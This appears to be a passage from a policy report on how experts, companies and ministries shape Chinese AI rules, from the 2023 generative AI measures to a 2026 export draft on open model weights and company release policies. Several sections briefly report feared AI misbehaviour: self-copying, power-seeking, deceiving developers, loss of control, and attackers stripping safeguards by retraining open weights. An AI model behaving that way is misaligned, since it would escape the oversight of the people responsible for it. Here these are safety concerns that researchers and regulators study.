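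### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. Events such as the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 form the top layer and give officials a problem to solve. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions they can consider. In the third layer, the "world of ideas", scholars, engineers, journalists and company lobbyists argue about what to do. Finally, Party and state bodies write the rule.

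The funnel is more useful as a list of places to look for influence than as a timetable, because ideas often move back up it or skip a layer. Foreign debate has no layer of its own and enters mostly through the world of ideas. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that when Chinese state media first mentioned deepfakes, in August 2018, the article was about an American military research project to detect fake videos. Chinese policy analysts had also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act before China wrote its first rules, but the Europeans took too long.

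Sheehan's funnel model gives experts a lot of room because he found no sign that Xi directed the details of the early AI rules. State media usually credit Xi with policies he has directed, but they hadn't done so for these rules. The rules also involved more compromise than policies he has managed closely, such as the Covid lockdowns. But Sheehan based the model on rules from 2021 to 2023. Xi has since given a major speech on AI and may now take a closer interest.

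### Studies that officials commission

The CAC has long experience controlling online content but few technical specialists. When its officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the detail that the companies' staff used metaphors to explain the algorithms.

In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and government bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, led the work. The committee studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and ways to detect illegal content. It held workshops with companies, collected examples of deepfake software and drafted a pledge of good behaviour for companies that recommend content. By 2020 companies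 could apply for a certificate based on the committee's technical requirements for news apps.

The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on synthetic media in 2022. Sheehan reconstructed the committee's work from a slide deck on the alliance's website. The slides are good evidence that the CAC wanted advice on these subjects before it regulated them, but they don't show which provisions came from the committee.

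Once drafting starts, officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some give general comments, while others write passages of the text. The CAC sometimes sets up a formal drafting group, and the head of the bureau in charge may rely on experts they already know. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries before the public sees it, and the ministries review it again after the public has commented. A scholar in the drafting group can therefore influence the basic design, while one who waits for the public comment period has to argue against a text that several ministries have already read.

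Chinese universities and think tanks also send officials short internal reports that the public never sees. This may be one of the most effective routes, since an official can accept an argument in private without admitting the first plan was wrong. It is also the hardest to study, because even if a scholar mentions years later that a leader read such a report, readers can seldom check the report or find out what the leader did with it.

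### Advice that nobody asked for

The best-documented case of outside influence began with sociologists. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and other researchers had spent years surveying food-delivery workers, whose routes and deadlines are set by algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work for a long article about riders who ran red lights to avoid being late. The article spread quickly online and caused public anger. In August 2021 the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms that would have required companies to protect delivery workers' pay and rest.

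Worker protection had little to do with the CAC's main job of controlling content, but advisers who had helped with the draft told Sheehan that the provision was added because of the article and the outcry. Their account is much stronger evidence of influence than similar wording, because it comes from people involved in the drafting. The companies also responded. Meituan said its algorithm now makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But although the state accepted the complaint from researchers and journalists, police often detained delivery workers who led strikes over it.

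In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in state media before. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan couldn't establish whether Tencent had lobbied for the term or officials had simply picked it up. The report may have backfired, because officials adopted its broad definition along with its milder term, so the rules covered AI-generated text and edited images as well as face swaps.

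Much less evidence links expert drafts of a national AI law to policy. Concordia AI organised an English translation of the first Model Law, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and foreign readers soon treated the text as a preview of legislation. The government still hasn't published its own draft for comparison.

The scholars read each other's work and official texts. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima Fujio (2025), a law professor at Kobe University, counted two references to open-source development in version 1.0 of the Model Law and 17 in version 2.0. He thinks version 2.0 may have taken its provisions on public funding and tax breaks from the rival draft by Zhang Linghan's group, which came out three weeks earlier. Version 1.0 repeated the balance between innovation and control that the CAC's generative AI rules had set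 out a month before, so when a model law and an official text agree, the scholars may have been following the officials.

### How the 2023 generative AI rules changed

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved a revised version on 23 May, according to the official text, and issued it jointly with six other bodies on 10 July. The CAC therefore had only 13 days after the comment deadline to finish its version, and the other bodies could have asked for changes over the next seven weeks.

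| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mentions research and development as well as public services | Covers public services and exempts research and internal use |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take steps to improve these qualities |
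| Forbidden content | Providers retrain the model or use similar methods within three months | Providers still have to correct the model, but without that deadline |
| Security assessment | Every generative AI service | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Excessive reliance on the service | Providers prevent it among all users | Providers prevent it among minors |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
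| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases | No fines of its own, though other laws still apply |

A few provisions became stricter. Providers now had to use foundation models from lawful sources, which affects anyone who builds a chatbot on downloaded weights. The CAC could also ask other agencies to block foreign services that broke the rules. Specialists disagree about whether the inspection rules became stricter. Kawashima thinks the CAC relaxed them by asking companies to explain their training data and algorithms instead of handing over information. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think the July text is stricter because companies may have to provide the data and algorithms themselves.

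#### What the critics had said

About two weeks after the draft appeared, Renmin University in Beijing held a conference on it. Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued that requiring accurate output conflicted with how generative AI works, and that regulators should begin by pursuing people who used the technology illegally. Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer who later worked on Zhang Linghan's draft law, also objected to a blanket requirement for truthful data and output.

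A language model predicts likely words and cannot reliably check whether they are true. Under a strict reading of the draft, a company would therefore have broken the rules whenever its chatbot made up a date.

Seven scholars proposed requiring security assessments only for services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people, an amendment that Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* described before the final text came out. Companies and lawyers also doubted that anyone could guarantee the accuracy of training data collected from the open internet or generated by other models. China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* reports that Wang Ran, a law scholar at Tianjin University, questioned whether China needed the new rules, since they closely resembled existing ones.

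State media printed some of this debate. China Daily (2023) warned that the draft was likely to impose heavy costs on business and society. But in the same newspaper's series on the consultation, *Time to specify AI service management norms* by Liu (2023), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for comprehensive technical, legal, ethical and social standards to deal with fraud, bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. So the CAC received expert support both for strict rules and for relaxing them.

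Sun and Zeng pointed out problems for open-source AI in particular. Developers often publish a model without revealing all its training data, and others then modify it repeatedly. A company that used the resulting model might be unable to describe its training data or retrain it. The draft also left open whether a model that people could download and install counted as a service to "the public".

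#### Why the CAC gave way

Almost every complaint about accuracy, data and scope has a matching change in the July text. Sun and Zeng say feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from institutes linked to the industry ministry, seems to have influenced the revision. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) also attributes the lighter burden to consultation with industry. *平衡与发展* (2023), by the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金, credits public comments with the exemption for research and internal use. Their firm, Han Kun, mentions in its comparison of the two texts that it had published its own criticism and suggestions in April, so it had some interest in concluding that comments worked.

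The seven scholars' amendment is the closest match, because they proposed a particular limit and the CAC adopted it. The amendment changed less in practice than on paper because the CAC interprets the limit so broadly.

But a change that matches a critic's advice is weak evidence that the critic caused it. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of CSET, who was then also on OpenAI's board, questioned the draft's data requirements, its mention of research and the full liability it placed on companies that provide an API. The CAC softened the data requirements and exempted research, but left API providers responsible. There is no sign that it was following her advice on the two points it changed, and specialists in several places had noticed the same obvious problems.

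Kawashima offers two other explanations. One is that on 28 April the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI and an environment for innovation, as well as to risks. He also infers that the ministries responsible for industry and science pushed back, since the final text carried their signatures and recognised their powers. He compares the revision to Beijing's easing of its campaign against large technology companies in 2022, when economic growth had slowed.

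Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported on 12 July that Premier Li Qiang had given strong support to large internet companies. The published rules followed a day later, but the CAC had approved its version seven weeks earlier, so Li's public remarks can't explain that decision. The same wish to revive the economy may lie behind both the remarks and the approval.

These explanations are compatible. Companies and scholars could have supplied technical reasons for a change, ministries could have insisted on it, and the Politburo's words would have made it hard for the CAC to refuse. The explanations also overlap in Cheng's case, since she was an expert critic who worked for an institute under one of the ministries that later signed.

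The revision also made open release easier. The China Project notes that the three-month retraining deadline would have been especially hard on open-source developers. The new exemption also made it clearer that a laboratory could develop a model without taking on a chatbot provider's duties. Sun and Zeng had already read the draft that way, so the CAC may have clarified its intention more than changed it. The published complaints came mainly from companies and lawyers worried about their own services, so the benefit to people who publish weights may have been a side effect.

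### TC260's drafting groups

Experts have a more regular role in technical standards. Companies, universities and state institutes send people to TC260's working groups to help write the standards. Between May and July 2023, while the CAC was revising its generative AI rules, the committee listed 48 forthcoming standards, three of them on generative AI.

In September 2024 TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide. It separates risks that come from AI's own models, data and systems from risks that come from how people use AI, and matches each risk with technical measures. It also warns that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Kawashima expected the framework to influence how officials applied the 2023 rules and designed a future AI law.

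China's national computer emergency response centre led a revision in September 2025, working with research institutes and companies. The new version added a category for wider social and environmental effects and criteria for grading risks. It also covered open-source models in more detail, including how a flaw in one model can spread to products built on it. Safety researchers had raised many of these concerns, so the revision is consistent with their advice reaching policymakers. But the public text doesn't show who wrote each passage or what they conceded to get it accepted.

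The committee was less receptive when it wrote the standard that companies use for filing. The standard's 2024 version had a paragraph on frontier risk, which the 2025 version left out of its requirements. Researchers may find it easier to get a warning into a voluntary framework because such a framework places almost no burden on companies.

Expert drafting can also make a standard more demanding. CSET found that the final filing standard was much more detailed than an earlier draft, including on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data.

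### Politburo lectures, court roundtables and state media

A few experts speak to China's leaders directly at the Politburo's regular study sessions, where a specialist gives a lecture. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. State media did not publish the lectures.

In 2018 Xi told the session that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". The following June, a government expert committee included "secure/safe and controllable" among its eight principles for AI. The session seems to have helped spread the phrase through the bureaucracy, but outsiders don't know whether Gao suggested it. Officials choose the subject and lecturer beforehand. Leaders may learn something new from some sessions, while others mainly show lower officials what the leaders already care about.

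Experts also advise judges through court roundtables. The Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal held one in May 2026, where Chen Bing presented his three-tier scheme for open-source technology and Gu Lingyun discussed the loss of oversight after release, as Cheung and Wang describe. Judges could use such advice when they decide whether the developer of an open model is liable for what a user did with it. Judges don't write the export catalogue, so the event is weak evidence about the commerce ministry's plans. But the court published an account of the discussion, so officials elsewhere could easily find Chen's proposal.

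State media can carry ideas to officials or explain officials' decisions to the public. On three consecutive days in September 2017, the People's Daily website published articles attacking news apps that relied on algorithms. The last article called for better regulation, and within months the authorities were summoning managers of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. Sheehan calls such coverage forward-looking because it helps prepare for a policy before officials adopt it. Other articles defend decisions officials have already made.

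By 27 July 2026 the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining tiered control of open models to a general audience. The commerce ministry had already spent weeks consulting companies, and it published its proposal in October. The commentary probably prepared the public for a plan that some officials were already working on, though it may have introduced other officials to the idea. State outlets can also make a decision look like expert consensus. After the 2023 rules came out, the CAC's WeChat account published an expert opinion in favour of the exemption for internal use.

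### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and CAICT. In Chinese it is called a research network on AI "development and safety", which reverses the order in the English name.

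Britain's institute is part of a government department and has staff who test models. The Chinese association mostly gives foreigners a group of experts to talk to, and it has no power to examine a model before release. It could still influence policy at home because CAICT and Tsinghua's Xue Lan already advise the government. Advisers like these can tell officials they know what they learned at foreign meetings.

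That gives them a chance to influence policy, but there is no public evidence that they used it to change a rule on releasing models. Membership also makes influence harder to trace. If CAICT's advice appeared in a regulation, it could have come through the association, the industry alliance or an ordinary request from the ministry.

### Dialogues between Chinese and foreign scientists

Scientists from China and the West have met several times since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" for AI, under which no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help design weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers.

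Six months later, TC260 warned in its framework about AI that copies itself and seeks power. But it had already mentioned self-copying AI in its filing standard of 29 February 2024, days before the Beijing meeting, so the later warning doesn't show that the scientists persuaded the committee. Both groups may have drawn on the same international research, or some of the same Chinese experts may have advised both.

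Thorbecke (2024), writing in September, urged policymakers in Washington and Beijing to learn from scientists who had shown that common ground was possible. When the two countries held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The talks made little progress.

A better sign came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in unofficial meetings for years, which probably made the agreement easier to draft, but both militaries also had their own obvious reasons to want it. Publishing model weights is a harder subject for such meetings because China's companies and diplomats gain a lot from it.

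### Do officials choose experts who already agree?

Experts may reach officials by all these routes without influencing policy. Officials decide whom to invite, and they can consult widely, quote the experts who support their plan and ignore the rest. They don't always publish the names of their advisers, and outsiders rarely hear about the advice they reject.

No known adviser persuaded the CAC to give up control of political content, and researchers who wanted that would be unlikely to be invited to advise. The 2023 revision kept the filing system and the requirement to uphold "socialist core values". Sheehan thinks that few people in the policy debate would openly oppose Party ideology and that officials would not consider a solution that contradicted Xi's stated wishes.

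But officials who agree with their advisers about the aim can still learn from them how to achieve it. In the 2023 rules, the CAC dropped its own demand for true and accurate output after experts explained that companies could not meet it. The protections for delivery workers are an even better counterexample, because they added a subject the CAC had shown little interest in. The experts also had help in both cases, since companies and ministries had their own reasons to want looser AI rules, and millions of people had read about the delivery workers.

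Researchers who want limits on open weights have fewer allies of that kind. The public isn't angry about model weights, and several large companies profit from publishing them. The security services might support limits, but they don't say so in public. The commerce ministry, which wrote the export proposal, may also have different advisers than the CAC does. Public accounts of its consultations mention companies such as Alibaba and lawyers from the Dacheng firm, but no safety researchers.

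## Did researchers shape the tiered approach?

Chinese legal scholars proposed tiers for open models before the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published its export draft, but there is little public evidence that they shaped it. Most of the draft's design has a closer source in older Chinese law, American rules or the needs of companies. The strictest scholars' main demand was that officials examine the most capable models before publication, but the ministries propose to license those releases automatically.

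### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of researchers' influence would be a distinctive detail that a scholar published before officials used it, such as a limit of 2 trillion parameters or an unusual combination of tests. Testimony from someone who helped write the text would also be strong evidence, like the explanation the CAC's advisers gave Sheehan of why the rules on algorithms protect delivery workers. A change to an early draft that matched a scholar's proposal would be almost as good if companies had opposed the proposal, since company lobbying couldn't explain the change.

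The fact that researchers published similar ideas first is weak evidence that they influenced the tiered approach. Governments already regulate more dangerous medicines, explosives and pesticides more strictly, so officials could easily have thought of tiers for AI independently.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose an analyst is 30% confident that scholars influenced the draft, and thinks officials would have used some kind of tiers 95% of the time with that influence and 90% of the time without it. Finding tiers in the draft should raise the analyst's confidence only to 31%. If the draft instead contained a number that only one scholar had ever proposed, and the analyst thought this would happen 20% of the time with influence and 1% of the time without it, the analyst's confidence should rise from 30% to about 90%.

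### The sequence of events

Cheung and Wang give the dates of the journal articles and the court roundtable. The table adds earlier official texts that used similar ideas.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The Data Security Law takes effect, with a system for classifying and grading data |
| August 2023 | The CAC's generative AI measures take effect and promise "classified and graded" supervision |
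| October 2023 | An American executive order uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations |
| 2024 | Zhou Hui publishes an article on the legal governance of open-source models |
| 2025 | Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin publish theirs on "responsible innovation" in open source |
| 24 May 2026 | The Supreme People's Court publishes an account of its roundtable, including Chen Bing's three tiers |
| June 2026 | Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei publish their article on open weights; MOFCOM's meetings with companies begin |
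| 7 July 2026 | Reuters reports the meetings |
| 27 July 2026 | The state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian explains tiers to a general audience |
| 16 October 2026 | MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) publish the export draft |

The scholars wrote before the ministry's talks, but officials were already talking about classes and grades before the scholars applied them to open models. The scholars' own contribution was to work out what such grades might mean for weights that anyone can download.

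The roundtable probably came too late to start the process. The court published its account about two weeks before the meetings with companies seem to have begun, and a ministry would normally need longer than that to choose a policy and call in Alibaba and ByteDance. Beijing was also tightening control over AI companies before then. Potkin reports that in 2026 the authorities investigated Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad, to see whether they had broken export control laws, and in early June issued broad new rules on overseas deals.

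On the day of the announcement, the state news agency Xinhua described the draft in words very like the scholars'. Its article *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) called it "a tiered and categorized management approach". But Xinhua was describing the easier treatment of certain kinds of export, such as the exemption for technology that is already public, whereas the scholars wanted to sort models by how sensitive or dangerous they are.

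### The scholars' tiers compared with the draft

| Subject | What the scholars proposed | What the draft does | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open models | Chen: a simple filing | Adds no licence | Close, but export law already worked this way |
| The most capable open models | Chen: real export controls and a security assessment | Requires a licence, but grants it automatically | Similar in form only |
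| Technology vital to national security | Chen: keep it closed, or share it within a controlled group | Bans some exports because of the training data or intended use | Partial |
| Models that can find software flaws | Huang Li: don't publish them | Restricts technology for finding flaws and bans technology for generating malicious code | Partial |
| Models that help make biological or chemical weapons | Huang: don't publish them | The ministry's explanation of the AI entries doesn't mention them | None |

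Chen's scheme looks most like the draft, but he may have taken his structure from MOFCOM. Since the early 2000s, Chinese export law has divided technology into prohibited, restricted and freely exportable classes. Chen's three levels follow the same pattern, and he proposed export controls for the middle one. The draft would therefore resemble his scheme even if nobody at the ministry had heard of him.

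The draft's ban on exporting models trained on core data also has an older source, because the category of core data comes from existing law. The ban applies regardless of the model's capabilities, whereas Chen's top level might include a model just because it was extremely good at something dangerous.

Huang's proposal is closer to the draft in subject, since both deal with hacking. But the draft offers an automatic licence for open-source releases of restricted AI technology, so a company could apparently publish a tool for finding software flaws, while Huang would want such a tool kept closed. Her worry about weapons seems to have had no effect on the AI entries, though the draft's biomedicine section does include technology related to disease-causing microbes.

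The automatic licence is the strongest evidence against the influence of these stricter scholars. If Moonshot wanted to publish a model with 4 trillion parameters, officials would assess it under Chen's plan and could refuse, but under the draft Moonshot would expect a licence almost at once without showing anyone a test result. Officials were already writing a licensing rule for these models, so they could easily have added an assessment if the scholars had persuaded them.

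Other researchers might be happier with the result. Fu, Jia and Peng (2026) argued in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* that open-source AI had not created any "incremental risk". Fu appears to be Alibaba's head of AI governance research. Zhang Linghan's 2024 draft law would have exempted free models altogether. Researchers' proposals ranged from an exemption to a ban, so almost any draft would have matched somebody's advice.

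MOFCOM's spokesperson said that the automatic licence would support building an "AI open-source innovation ecosystem" (人工智能开源创新生态体系), according to 谢 and 黄. Long Yuntao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had used the same twelve characters in the title of their 2025 article. The match is weak evidence of influence because the phrase consists of stock official vocabulary, and the abstract by Zhang and Xu has a similar phrase about building an open-weight ecosystem. Both the article and the spokesperson may have taken the wording from another government text.

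### A closer match at the Supreme People's Court

The Supreme People's Court may have taken more from scholars than MOFCOM did. On 7 September 2026 it issued its first guidelines for judges on AI disputes, which Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) explains. Under the guidelines, the publisher of an open-source project can avoid liability for other people's misuse if it publicly explained the project's functions and security risks beforehand. The Model Law had proposed nearly the same condition in April 2024 for developers who publish part of an AI system. The court also tells judges to consider the publisher's safety measures, which the Model Law would have required from developers of complete models.

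The idea is fairly specific, the scholars published it first, and the court had discussed open-source AI with academics in May. But this description of the rule comes from Zhao Jingwu, a Beihang University scholar who complained in 2024 that AI law had become preoccupied with risk, and the court's own text may be less similar to the Model Law than his summary is. Warning people about a known danger can also reduce liability in other areas of law, so the judges could have found the idea elsewhere.

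It is still better evidence of academic influence than anything in the export draft. If scholars did persuade the court, they made it easier to publish models. Guangming Online doesn't mention any tiers in the guidelines, although Chen had presented his tiers at the court's event. The omission is weak evidence against his influence, since judges can't set up a licensing system.

### The American threshold

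The clearest sign of borrowing in the export draft is its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as in an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more computing power than that, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Chinese officials looking for a foreign example could also have used the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

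Another American rule was closer to the draft's purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad, again with a threshold of 10²⁶. Cheung and Wang note that it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The Chinese draft also requires a licence to transfer weights and excludes models that are already public. Unlike the American rule, it requires a licence for new open releases and adds tests based on a model's size and ranking.

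Scholars could have helped bring these rules to officials' attention. Cheng Ying wrote about an American disclosure threshold in 2024, and Zhang and Xu discussed how American law treats uploaded weights. But MOFCOM's staff routinely deal with American export controls and would be unlikely to need a law journal to learn about these rules.

Trivium China's idea that Beijing wanted a power like Washington's is plausible as a motive, but it explains little about the design of the Chinese draft. Potkin reports that Anthropic had to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone to obey the American order of June, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The Chinese draft avoids that problem by not restricting hosted services.

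### Hacking fears, routine revisions and lobbying

Officials' reported alarm about Mythos could explain the draft's entries on hacking. But none of the three tests for large models measures hacking ability, so a fairly small model that excelled at hacking might not meet any of them.

The same fear can support the opposite policy. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, responded to Mythos by saying China should develop its own. The security services may have asked for the entries on hacking, but MOFCOM's Security and Control Bureau issued the notice and would probably have mentioned security anyway.

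The ministry describes the revision as routine and says it has adjusted the catalogue with MOST several times since 2001. This explains much of the draft's form. The entry on polysilicon, a raw material for solar panels, covers production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. A limit of 2 trillion parameters applies the same kind of rule to AI. The draft offers the automatic licence not only for open source but also for some licensing of drug research and for exports needed in public health emergencies.

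The two ministries had already put AI in the catalogue in August 2020, when they restricted technology for personalised recommendations while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. So they were willing to control AI exports years before most scholars wrote about open weights. But this precedent doesn't explain why they acted in October 2026, or why companies had to start registering exports that same day.

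The parameter limit probably came from someone following the latest models. In August the state television programme Focus Report (焦点访谈) praised Kimi K3 and the smaller Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026). Two months later the draft set its limit a little below the size of Qwen3.8-Max. Engineers at the companies or at a government institute could have supplied that number more easily than a law professor.

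The best evidence of company influence is the list of exports that qualify for an automatic licence. It includes open-source releases, but also exports for running a company's own data centres abroad, having chips manufactured abroad and doing joint research with foreign resources. Chinese chip designers sometimes depend on foreign factories, and needing an ordinary licence for each design could delay their production. Companies are much more likely than scholars of open-source law to have raised that problem, and MOFCOM had been consulting the companies for months. The Dacheng lawyers' claim that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns fits this explanation.

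The exception for open source also suited at least one company at the talks. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that safety comes from wide participation and oversight, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. The memo gives a good idea of what Z.ai would have told the ministry if asked, though a memo to staff isn't lobbying.

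Some people in the industry dislike the idea of tiers. On 3 November, during the comment period, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, criticised a suggestion to sort models into three classes and restrict access to the strongest. China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026) reported that he thought people might be underestimating today's models, because new training methods could unlock more of their abilities years later. He preferred solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry standards.

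Liu has a good argument against treating a model in the lowest class as permanently safe, but a weaker one for giving up on tiers, since a regulator who expects hidden abilities could set the limits lower. The newspaper doesn't connect his remarks to the export draft, and the suggestion he criticised sounds more like Chen's scheme. But if Alibaba's negotiators agreed with him, the companies probably won exceptions to a system they hadn't wanted.

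### Who advised on the draft?

Only the two Dacheng lawyers have been publicly named as taking part in the consultations. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quoted several experts the day after the announcement, including the trade professor Cui Fan, the engineer Zhao Qiuyan and the lawyer Ren Qing. They supported the draft, but the newspaper didn't describe any of them as an adviser. They may have helped with it, or they may just be people a state newspaper can rely on for supportive comments.

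The public consultation is no easier to study. MOFCOM (商务部) took comments by email, fax or post. People had to give their contact details and employer, and organisations had to stamp their comments with an official seal. MOFCOM didn't promise in its notice to publish the comments, and no scholar's submission is publicly known. Chen could have asked the ministry to replace the automatic licence with a security assessment, and no one outside the ministry would know.

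MOFCOM's silence about researchers is only weak evidence against their influence, because the ministry probably would not have mentioned them even if they had helped. Some may have sent officials private reports.

### How much influence the evidence supports

Judging by the public evidence, the export draft would probably look much the same if no Chinese scholar had written about open weights. Scholars may have given officials a convenient way to discuss a middle course between publishing everything and closing the best models, which could have made that course easier to defend inside the government. But nobody has traced any threshold, exemption or ban in the draft to a particular researcher.

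The final catalogue could change that judgement, because outsiders will be able to compare it with the draft. If the ministries add a security assessment for new open releases of the most capable models, the rules will be closer to Chen's proposal. Lobbying by companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't explain that change, because it would go against their interests, but a serious hacking incident in the meantime could. If the ministries only raise the parameter limit, the change will more likely have come from the companies.

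## How does safety research affect what companies release?

Safety researchers have had a clearer effect on companies' release rules than on the export draft. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy whose risk categories closely match those in a framework by Chinese researchers. About a week earlier, Concordia AI, which helped write the framework, had published safety tests that DeepSeek paid for. But the policy is voluntary and very new, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek would follow it if doing so seriously hurt its business.

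### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 for developers to adopt. It sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early signs that a model is approaching a red line. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, one red line in biology is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers would test for this partly with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions about dangerous biology and laboratory work. A model near a yellow line would need stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a red line could stop its development or release.

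*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as a way to extend policies, such as those of the American company Anthropic, that require stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the framework to leading models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Such results become outdated quickly. A year later, for example, Kimi K3 successfully attacked a simulated network.

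Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), it has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The 2025 tests treated uncontrolled AI research as a separate area, but version 2.0 apparently includes it under loss of control. For a model in the yellow zone, version 2.0 recommends checking users' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers use the model. A developer can't do any of this for weights that people have downloaded.

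Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion framework for open weights in November 2026. Three of its eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which is one of the companies that would have to follow the framework's advice.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do by retraining it, and how well society could cope. They recommend an overall judgement and give no formula for combining these factors. They mainly conclude that a developer should judge open weights by the most dangerous version somebody could make from them. One skilled team could remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. A model that is acceptable behind a filtered API might therefore be too dangerous to release as open weights.

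| Zone | What the developer should do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish them, if the risk is acceptable even after others modify the model |
| Yellow | Release them in stages, give them only to vetted researchers, or offer an API while still assessing them |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through the API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare and Z.ai a chance to change its mind. It also benefited Z.ai commercially, because the company could sell access before anyone could download the model.

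### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek reportedly completed an evaluation of frontier risks in 2025 but did not publish the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). The document it published on 3 December 2026 is a 12-page summary of an internal policy.

DeepSeek approves hosted and open releases separately, and it tests models for open release with the server's filters off. It looks for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

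The tests cover both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu gives the example of deception. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted.

In each risk area, DeepSeek then compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. It uses the comparison to place the new model in one of three tiers.

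| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analyse how close it is to the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
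| L3 | At least as capable as the leading closed models | Show that it is safely below the red lines, record the evidence internally and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The minimum of seven probably comes from China's trial rules on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect in December 2023 and set the same minimum for such committees.

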